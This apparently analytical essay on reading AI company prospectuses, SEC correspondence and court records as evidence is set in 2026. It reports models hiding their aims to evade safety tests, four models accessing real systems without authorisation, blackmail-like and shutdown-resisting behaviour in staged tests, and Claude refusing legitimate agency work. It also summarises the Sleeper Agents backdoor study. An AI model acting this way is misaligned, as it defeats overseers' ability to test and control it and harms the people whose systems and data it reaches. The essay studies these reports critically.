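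Usvyatsky and McKenna had tried to guess the SEC staff's concerns before the letters came out. In May they compared SpaceX's confidential draft, by then public, with the finished prospectus, on the theory that many of the changes were answers to the SEC. The letters confirmed several of their guesses, including comments on the risk factors, shareholders' rights and how long SpaceX expects its equipment to last. The comparison could not reveal a question if SpaceX persuaded the staff that no change was necessary. Usvyatsky and McKenna also judged for themselves whether their guesses were right.

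The staff repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not report monthly active users and similar measures. They also asked whether SpaceX should break down its AI business in more detail. These questions are more about the business than about what Grok can do, as expected from an agency that protects investors, but they can still help a researcher. A company that will not publish a usage figure its competitors publish may have a disappointing one, although it may also think the figure is misleading.

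SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic was another topic, and Anthropic's prospectus covers the relationship from the other side. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus names SpaceX among the few customers on which the company relies. When both parties to a deal have filed prospectuses, a reader can check each account against the other.

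Anthropic's correspondence with the SEC may take longer to appear than the legal minimum. Usvyatsky and McKenna note that the design software company Figma went public on July 31, 2025, but its letters did not come out until September 25. A similar delay would put the release of Anthropic's letters in mid-January 2027.

### Models that write the code and do the safety research

Anthropic's prospectus contains more about the behaviour of AI models than SpaceX's does. In one of its most important statements, reported by Nolan, the company says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". The share of code was over 80%, according to a public figure from June reported by Tom's Hardware.

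Those are claims about the present, so buyers could sue if they were false, but they are not really statements against interest. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI improves its own successors, and on that reading a model that does research is a selling point. Anthropic had a reason to make the claim both in the prospectus and in public, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if the incentives differed.

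Anthropic then warned investors that misaligned behaviour inside the company could introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If one model helps to train the next, a flaw could pass from one to the other, and staff might rely on the flawed model to look for it. Mills adds that the models could work too fast for human reviewers to monitor them.

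Anthropic also told investors that its models now get around some safety techniques more successfully, partly by hiding their aims or conduct, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Developers measure alignment largely by putting a model in tempting situations and watching what it does. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere, which would raise its score without improving its conduct in ordinary use.

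This is probably the most valuable admission in the risk factors. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, yet it cast doubt on its own evidence that they are safe. A typical software company would have no reason to copy the sentence. Anthropic said that the models have already got better at evading some techniques, but only that measurement may get worse in the future.

Anthropic had given a more reassuring account two months earlier in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report's headings describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". The two documents are compatible, because the headings concern particular models at a particular time and the prospectus concerns a trend. The report also lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. The two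 statements about testing should not count as independent sources, since they may rest on the same staff's work.

### Incidents and amendments

Anthropic was most specific about events that had happened. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

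The account gives the number of models, the setting and the sequence of actions, so the affected organisations could contradict it if it were wrong. It also shows that the models had some ability to break into real systems, since they could not have caused the incident otherwise. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This statement deserves less weight because it favours Anthropic, it concerns motives more than actions, and Anthropic held the evidence.

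Other alarming passages contained little that was new to people who follow the company. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It had published similar results in 2025, from staged tests in which a model learned that someone planned to replace it.

Anthropic changed its risk factors within a week of making them public. The amendment of November 2 mainly added third-quarter accounts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), but it also included a new statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based this statement on internal estimates and expectations for future models. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which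 ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do.

An addition like this is harder to dismiss as standard wording. Anthropic had no rival's sentence to copy, and someone decided between October 26 and November 2 that investors needed it. The SEC's letters may show whether the staff asked for it. The sentence still calls for caution because "imminently" gives no date and Anthropic wrote the test it expects to meet. Its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to the policy, so a researcher should read the version in force in November before deciding how much acceleration Anthropic was predicting.

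In the same amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Its commitment to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion since the first public version. Contracts of that size are good evidence that the managers expect demand for their models to keep growing, because the company has to pay even if they are wrong, which they might well be. Mills notes that Anthropic admitted underestimating its computing needs in the past, and the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss primarily on expensive short-term computing and the cost of a donation programme.

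### How likely is a catastrophe?

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, but press coverage of the prospectus mentions no probability. People at the company have given figures elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

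Amodei has sometimes sounded less worried. In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI companies who writes under the username So8res, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares was choosing quotations to make a case against Anthropic.

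These estimates are hard to compare. Amodei's 2023 range of 10% to 25% was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which includes disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger's estimate, unlike Amodei's, has a deadline. Someone who had feared 50% might even describe 10% as "not all that high".

"Could pose" is consistent with all of these figures, but also with a probability of one in a million. Anthropic has good legal reasons to be vague. Investors could challenge the basis for a stated probability, and the safe harbour for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. The same caution may explain why the prospectus passages that Ortutay quotes don't say when AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Ortutay reports that Amodei did give a timeframe in September, when he warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm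 of agents to seize the whole internet in six months to a year.

Anthropic indirectly indicated how large a disaster it has in mind when it warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The warning does not address how likely such a loss is.

### Unusually frank, or watered down?

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "an unusually candid warning", and its length is part of the case for that description. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. That is about 14% of the 277 pages SpaceWar reports for the whole SpaceX document. But Mills also gives a count of 50,400 words for the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. That is almost as long as Anthropic's section, so length evidently doesn't show that a company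 expects to endanger humanity.

Mowshowitz reads the same pages as an attempt to sound like a normal company. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage that Ortutay quotes supports his objection. In it, Anthropic says the danger is greatest if AI systems are misused, copied, turned into weapons or "allowed to operate" very autonomously, but doesn't say who would allow it, though Anthropic itself is an obvious candidate. The company is more direct about oversight, saying that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

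He also thinks that Anthropic understates how much it would give up for safety. He says it is willing to embed outside evaluators, but will take the other steps in "Pacing the Frontier", a plan for managing the speed of AI progress, only if the whole industry does. A risk factor does not oblige a company to do anything about the risk. Anthropic acknowledged that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, but it can still keep releasing models at the same speed.

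Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Investors lose little when a doctor's skills fade, so a prospectus is a poor place to look for that harm. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public. The company's legal form supports his case, because Anthropic says on the cover of the prospectus that it must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects.

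The candour may also serve the company. Ortutay says that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways its main selling point. Investors may take a warning that a technology could endanger the world as a claim that it is very powerful. But the warnings also carry some legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its own public statements about AI risk as something that opponents "may" use against it in court.

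A warning about human extinction probably does little to lower Anthropic's share price, because extinction would affect every company. If investors came to believe in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, they would have to lower the expected value of all companies and would have no particular reason to sell Anthropic. A more ordinary admission in a prospectus, such as that one large customer is about to leave, can lower the share price more.

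Investors were not deterred. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, and the company sold them at $83. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

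Anthropic was frank about what its models have done and the limits of its tests, but much less forthcoming about how likely it thinks a disaster is and what it would give up to prevent one. Mowshowitz's criticism is fair on those last two subjects.

### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

Documents written for private investors call for more caution. OpenAI gave investors such a document in March 2026, before it submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. Section 11 does not cover private sales of shares, and SEC staff do not normally review the documents used in them. Outsiders tend to see only the passages that journalists quote. Rule 10b-5 still applies, so a precise factual claim in such a document is some evidence, but readers can infer little from the absence of a warning.

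The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A Hong Kong prospectus usually includes an industry overview by a consultant the company has hired. Zhipu used figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan to present itself as China's largest independent developer of large language models by revenue in 2024. "Independent" excludes giants such as Alibaba, and a ranking by revenue compares sales, not how far Zhipu's models were behind those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

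Nearly every prospectus warns about stronger competitors, so a general warning would not settle that question for either company. To measure the gap, a reader needs a named test, a named rival model and a date. Even with those details, the company may have chosen a test that favors its own model.

### Do warnings about AI mean anything?

Most listed companies do not build AI models, but many now warn investors about AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 US companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They found more than 110,000 matches. They read a random sample of 385, of which only two had nothing to do with AI. Their counts are probably slightly low because the search may have missed relevant passages, but they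 did not measure how many.

In the reports for 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors. By 2024, 43% did, about seven times the share in 2022. Mentions in the "Business" section rose more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. The researchers also hand-labelled 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and they judged many of the disclosures to be generic or to lack detail on how the company was addressing the risk.

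About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their description of the business. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that these companies may see significant risks from AI even though it is not central to what they do. That is plausible for a bank worried about fraud. But the figures would look the same if law firms had added a paragraph on AI to the template they give every client, so a count of mentions cannot show whether a company is worried about AI or copied standard text.

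The spread of these warnings limits what any one of them can show. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a company has a certain problem, and that the company has published a warning. By Bayes' rule:

P(problem | warning) = P(warning | problem) × P(problem) ÷ P(warning)

The first term on the right cannot exceed 1, so the answer cannot exceed P(problem) ÷ P(warning). As more companies publish the warning, this ceiling falls and the warning becomes less useful to readers. If 20% of companies have the problem and 43% publish the warning, a company with the warning has at most a 20 ÷ 43, or about 47%, chance of having the problem. Among software companies, over 75% mentioned AI in their risk factors in 2024, which lowers the ceiling to about 27%. In 2020, when 4% of all companies mentioned AI, there was no such ceiling, and a mention could in principle have been conclusive.

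Companies can also warn of too few risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies often under-reported the risks of climate change and cyberattacks until regulators intervened. After the SEC issued guidance on cyberattacks, companies wrote more about them, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

### Specific words and changed words

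Finance researchers have used share prices to study the same question, and their results are more encouraging than the complaints about boilerplate suggest. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk, and that investors took the information into account. Longer risk disclosures were therefore a sign of greater risk in the years studied, but they may be a weaker sign now. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, while the text became more repetitive and less specific.

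Specific wording seems to be a better sign. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software to count the names of people, places and organisations in risk factors, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports that scored higher, and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. A researcher can apply the same test to AI filings by hand. Anthropic's account of the four models would score well, as would its discussion of a dispute with the Pentagon, because that discussion includes named parties and court rulings that anyone can look up. Its sentence about existential risk would score poorly because it contains no name, date or number.

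Changes from one year to the next may reveal even more. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports with the ones they had filed a year earlier. One of its measures, cosine similarity, treats each document as a list of word counts. It equals 1 if two documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Most companies changed their reports little, presumably because copying last year's text is easy and safe.

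Companies that made large changes to the wording of their reports did worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in companies with stable wording and bet against those with changed wording would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with the previous year's.

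The results have limits for studying AI. Share prices reflect what matters to profits, and a dangerous ability might raise a company's share price. Trading strategies also tend to weaken after academics publish them. A similarity score for a whole document can miss the most important kind of change, because replacing "may" with "has" in one sentence of a 50,000-word report hardly affects the score. Comparing the two versions sentence by sentence, which any word processor can do, is slower but will catch it.

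SpaceX and Anthropic should both file their first annual reports by the end of March 2027, which will allow the first comparison of this kind for either company. Researchers should check SpaceX's sentences on orbital computing and Grok's modes, and Anthropic's sentences, including the one saying that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". If Anthropic writes that this ability has declined, or drops the sentence without explanation, researchers should ask what changed.

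## What does court evidence show about what AI systems can do?

Court records contain some of the best evidence about AI systems. In a lawsuit, unlike in a prospectus, an opponent with money or a reputation at stake tries to prove the other side wrong, and a judge or jury may decide who is right. But the records also contain some of the worst evidence, because they include lawyers' accusations as well as engineers' emails.

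### From allegation to finding

An allegation in a complaint is the weakest part of the record, because the plaintiff usually writes it before discovery and may rely on news reports or inference. When Anthropic sued the US Department of War in March 2026, it alleged that Claude was "reportedly" the Department's most widely used frontier model, so even Claude's maker was repeating what others had said. An allegation becomes much stronger if the defendant admits it in the answer.

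Briefs rank slightly higher than allegations, because in the later stages of a case a lawyer has to cite evidence for each factual claim. A reader should judge the cited exhibit rather than the brief's description of it. If the lawyer cites only their own earlier filings, the claim is no stronger than an allegation.

Declarations come next, because a named person risks prosecution for lying in one. The paragraphs to read first are those where the witness explains how they know the facts. A finance chief, such as Anthropic's in the same case, is a good witness to revenue but not to how a model behaves. A declaration also covers only what one side wanted to raise.

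In a deposition, the opposing side chooses the subjects, and its lawyer can repeat a question until the witness answers it. But some witnesses are coached, and some claim to have forgotten inconvenient facts.

Internal documents usually deserve more weight than the same employees' later sworn statements, because employees write them without a court in mind. But an email can be mistaken, sarcastic or written to impress a boss, and a lawyer may have picked it from a million pages.

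Cross-examination at trial can help clarify an ambiguous email. The lawyer asks the person who wrote it what the ambiguous phrase meant, and the jury decides whether to believe the explanation. This works less well on technical subjects, because a lawyer who doesn't understand how a model is built may not notice an evasive answer.

The strongest court evidence is a finding by a judge or jury, who have no stake in the product and have heard both sides. A finding carries the most weight if both parties presented evidence on the point and contested it, and less if one side conceded it or the law required the judge to defer to a government agency. Courts also leave many interesting questions undecided because they can settle the case without answering them.

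This ranking is only a starting point, because an engineer's declaration about her own tests can be better evidence than a chief executive's trial testimony about them.

### Does Anthropic have a "kill switch"?

In early 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He did so under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, so two courts ruled on much the same facts.

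The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the government's technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

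Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a sworn declaration. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He said that Anthropic hands a finished model to the Department or one of its contractors, that this copy stays fixed, and that Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or turn it off. To change Claude's behaviour, he said, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

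The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk from updated models. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, and found that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" to deployed models. The word "undisputedly" matters because the government supplied no evidence of how a back door would work, so Lin did not have to choose between rival technical accounts. According to Lawfare, a legal news site, both sides had asked her to make a final decision based on the written filings, so nobody cross-examined Ramasamy in front of her. Lin also noted that one part of her ruling did not depend on Ramasamy's declaration.

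The finding is still good evidence, mainly because the government did not contradict it. The Department controls the systems on which Claude runs, and Michael had told the court about an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government would have had strong reason to tell the judge if the auditors had found a way in, but it never claimed that they had.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held, without relying on a kill switch, that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they answered Ramasamy's point by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour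 each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

| Question | District court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
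|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic reach into a deployed model? | No, and the government offered no evidence that it can | Answered by pointing to new versions |
| Could it change Claude in a new version? | Yes, as many defence suppliers could with their products | Yes, through training |
| Is it likely to do so against the Department's wishes? | The government gave no concrete reason to think so | The Department could reasonably fear it |
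| What does the statute cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |

The two rulings are compatible on the technology, because Anthropic can have no control over the copy of Claude that the Department already runs but a great deal of control over the next one. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her statute. Their ruling is later and comes from a higher court, but it is weaker evidence about Claude than that suggests, because they were deciding whether the Department had adequate support for its fear, which could be reasonable and still wrong.

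Neither court settled whether the Department's tests would catch a hidden change in a new version. Lin observed that the government had offered no evidence that they would miss one. Anthropic's own researchers had published some in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester whose prompts never gave the year as 2024 would have seen a normal model.

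Anthropic's prospectus warns, Nolan reports, that the company's models have become better at hiding their aims, which also makes the tests sound less reassuring. The warning is about unintended flaws, whereas the Department feared deliberate sabotage. But the testers Ramasamy described also judge a model by its responses to prompts, so a model that hides its aims could mislead them.

### Two incidents, read differently

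The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing government work "on more than one occasion". One known example, from 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can make Claude refuse a legitimate request, but it is poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic was interfering. The version built for national security users also has different restrictions.

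The other incident concerned the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael stated that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. The following month, Amodei (2026) stated publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Lin found no evidence of whether the unnamed executive had been asking about the law, about morality or about whether Claude could do the job. Asking a contractor a question is also different from objecting to the Department. A deposition of the executive could have clarified what the question was about, but without one, the evidence does not establish that Amodei's statement was false.

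On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

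The same summary reverses the view of the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, apparently because a "not" was dropped. According to the summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a risk, but the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny make clear that she argued it did not. Researchers who cited the summary without opening the opinion would have repeated the error.

### What Anthropic tells the public about monitoring and weapons

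Anthropic advertises its ability to catch people who misuse Claude. In his February statement, Amodei said the company had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party in which the attackers tried to abuse the model. In court, the company said it cannot see anything the Department does with Claude.

Both can be true because they describe different products. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The national security version has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A general claim such as "we monitor Claude for misuse" would be accurate for most customers but wrong for national security users, who are among the most important.

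The court papers also clarify what kind of limit the two bans were. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Department's systems. Amodei called the bans "safeguards", which could suggest a technical barrier. The admission is awkward for Anthropic because the company would have had to trust the Department to keep its word, but it also supported Anthropic's argument in court that it could not interfere. Claude's training may still lead it to refuse some prohibited tasks, but Anthropic could not see whether it did.

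The company has been more consistent about weapons. Amodei wrote publicly that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He had made a similar argument about Claude in private emails to the Department, which the government later filed in court. The emails are better evidence than the public statement because he wrote them during a negotiation in which Anthropic stood to lose business by admitting a weakness. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also submitted a declaration that Lin cited on the same point.

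The complaint weakens the claim somewhat. "Anthropic has never tested Claude for those uses," the company's lawyers wrote, in a passage that longform.social quotes. Lin, by contrast, summarised Amodei's emails as basing his view on Claude's "training and testing". Anthropic had probably tested Claude in general and seen it make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a weapon, but never tested it as part of one. The company's doubts look sincere and well informed, but these papers contain no measurement of how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

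### Was GPT-4 artificial general intelligence?

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024. He alleged, among other things, that GPT-4 was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded AGI, so if GPT-4 qualified, Microsoft had no right to it.

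Musk had no inside access to GPT-4. He relied on its exam scores and on a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that it could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" weakens the paper as evidence that GPT-4 was AGI.

OpenAI denied the allegation. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that reached the press that GPT-4 could handle small tasks in many jobs, but that people still did vastly more of the economy's work. His comparison measures how much employers use a model, which can lag well behind what the model can do. OpenAI's charter gives a better test by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 did not meet that test because it needed a person to guide it through most longer jobs.

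OpenAI has often suggested publicly that it is close to AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and in August he presented GPT-5 as a significant step towards it. Neither statement contradicts Kwon, who was writing about an older model. But OpenAI's incentives depended on the audience. Talk of approaching AGI attracts investors and staff, while an announcement that AGI had arrived would have put its most important partnership in question.

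No court decided whether GPT-4 qualified. Musk dropped the state case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court two months later. The claims that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding. OpenAI's win therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 qualified.

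The trial did produce useful testimony about a different model, xAI's Grok. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI, his company, had trained Grok using OpenAI's models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Musk answered that the practice was common in the industry and, when pressed, that xAI had partly done so. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, and Musk was accusing OpenAI of misconduct, so he had little reason to make this admission if it was untrue. His testimony suggests that some of Grok's ability comes from OpenAI's models. It doesn't establish how much, and the jury didn't need to decide that.

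### Warnings, guarantees and who writes them

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI successfully used its product's unreliability as a defence. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link but produced a summary anyway, in which the plaintiff accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

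Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, ChatGPT had just displayed a message that it could not read the document, and Riehl knew from experience that its output was sometimes made up. He confirmed within about an hour and a half that the story was false. Cason also held that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part and could not recover damages, so OpenAI would probably have won even without the warnings.

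The case provides little evidence about ChatGPT. Everyone agreed that the system had invented an accusation, but the court did not need to know how often it did so. OpenAI also lost nothing by admitting that its product makes mistakes, because the admission helped the company in a defamation suit.

OpenAI's marketing at the time broadly matched its defence. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it advertised the bar exam result and a 40% improvement over its predecessor in internal tests of factual accuracy, but warned in the same post that the model still invented facts. Its later marketing fit the defence less well. In August 2025, three months after the ruling, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. GPT-5 was a newer and more accurate model, so this doesn't contradict what OpenAI's lawyers had argued. But their defence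 depended on what users could reasonably expect, and Altman's comparison makes it harder to use again.

ShotSpotter sells police forces a system of microphones and software that detects gunshots and estimates where they came from. The company guaranteed its customers 80% accuracy. At a 2017 trial in San Francisco, ShotSpotter forensic analyst Paul Greene testified that the guarantee came from the company's sales and marketing department, not its engineers.

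Greene was under oath, worked with the system and had nothing to gain from embarrassing his employer, so there is little reason to doubt him. His answer shows that nobody should have cited the 80% as a test result. It does not prove that the real accuracy was below 80%, because a guarantee can be a commercial promise about when customers get money back, and the engineers might have measured a higher figure. A researcher who finds a round number in an AI company's advertising can ask, as the lawyer asked Greene, who worked it out and from what data.

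### What the record leaves out

Anthropic's dispute with the Department was unusually open because the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. In a lawsuit between two companies, a protective order normally hides the test results a researcher most wants, so the public exhibits are a poor sample of what the parties know.

Settlements remove whole cases from the court evidence. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a crash while using its Autopilot driving software. The amount remained confidential, and no jury decided whether Tesla had oversold what Autopilot could do. If companies tend to settle when their own documents are damaging, the cases that courts decide will make AI products look better than they are.

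One piece of evidence can also look like several when lawyers repeat it. In April 2026 Newsday carried a report that Anthropic had told the appeals court, in a 96-page filing, that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The filing was legal argument, and Ramasamy had already sworn to the same thing in March, so it added no new evidence. At other times lawyers do not give clear answers. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes a hearing in the music publishers' copyright suit against Anthropic at which the judge called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

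Even a sworn expert statement can contain errors made by AI. In April 2025, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen submitted a declaration about how many of Claude's conversations the two sides should sample. The publishers' lawyer told the court that one of the academic articles she cited did not exist. Anthropic's lawyers replied that the article was real and the link correct, but that Claude had supplied a false title and the wrong authors when they used it to format the citation. Their own check had missed the mistake. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the affected paragraph and wrote that the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

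The explanation is believable because it embarrassed both Anthropic and its law firm. It is also evidence about Claude's reliability in spring 2025, when lawyers with every reason to be careful gave the model a routine clerical task and the correct source, and it still invented the details. One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, but researchers should look up the citations in any recent declaration before relying on them.

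## Were companies right about how much their models memorise?

AI companies have told regulators, judges and the public that language models learn patterns and rarely store or reproduce their training texts. A lot of money depends on this claim, because a model that contains a novel might be an illegal copy of it. Outsiders can check the claim unusually easily, because Meta lets anyone download the parameters of its Llama models (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone can query the other companies' models.

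### What four companies told the Copyright Office

Google and OpenAI both denied that models store copies of their training data when they responded to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a notice that asked for views on training AI with copyrighted works. Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model, as quoted in the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report* (May 2025). OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", according to The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026).

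Other statements acknowledged that models can memorise some of their training data. Anthropic (2023) wrote that parameters, "not the content itself, compose the model", but added that a model could memorise portions of its training data "in more limited circumstances". It also warned that determined users might get around its safeguards. In a second submission, OpenAI conceded that models memorise text "on rare occasions", which it called "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study in which one model had memorised about 1% of its training data.

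Meta's figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from a study of GPT-J, a model built by a research group, although Meta had already released two generations of Llama. The U.S. Copyright Office also points out that the study found a rate of at least 1%, and that GPT-J's training set contained over 200 million documents, so even 1% may not be trivial.

All four companies had reason to play down memorisation, because copyright owners were already suing them and the penalty for error in a consultation response is low. Their opponents exaggerated too. The Association of American Publishers claimed in its *Reply Comments* (2023) that training extracts only an author's exact words and their order, not facts or ideas. But models can explain facts in new words, which they could not do if they had learned nothing else.

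Learning patterns can include storing text, because a pattern can be as general as English grammar or as specific as the next fifty words of one novel. Both sides were wrong to treat the two as opposites.

### OpenAI's answer to The New York Times

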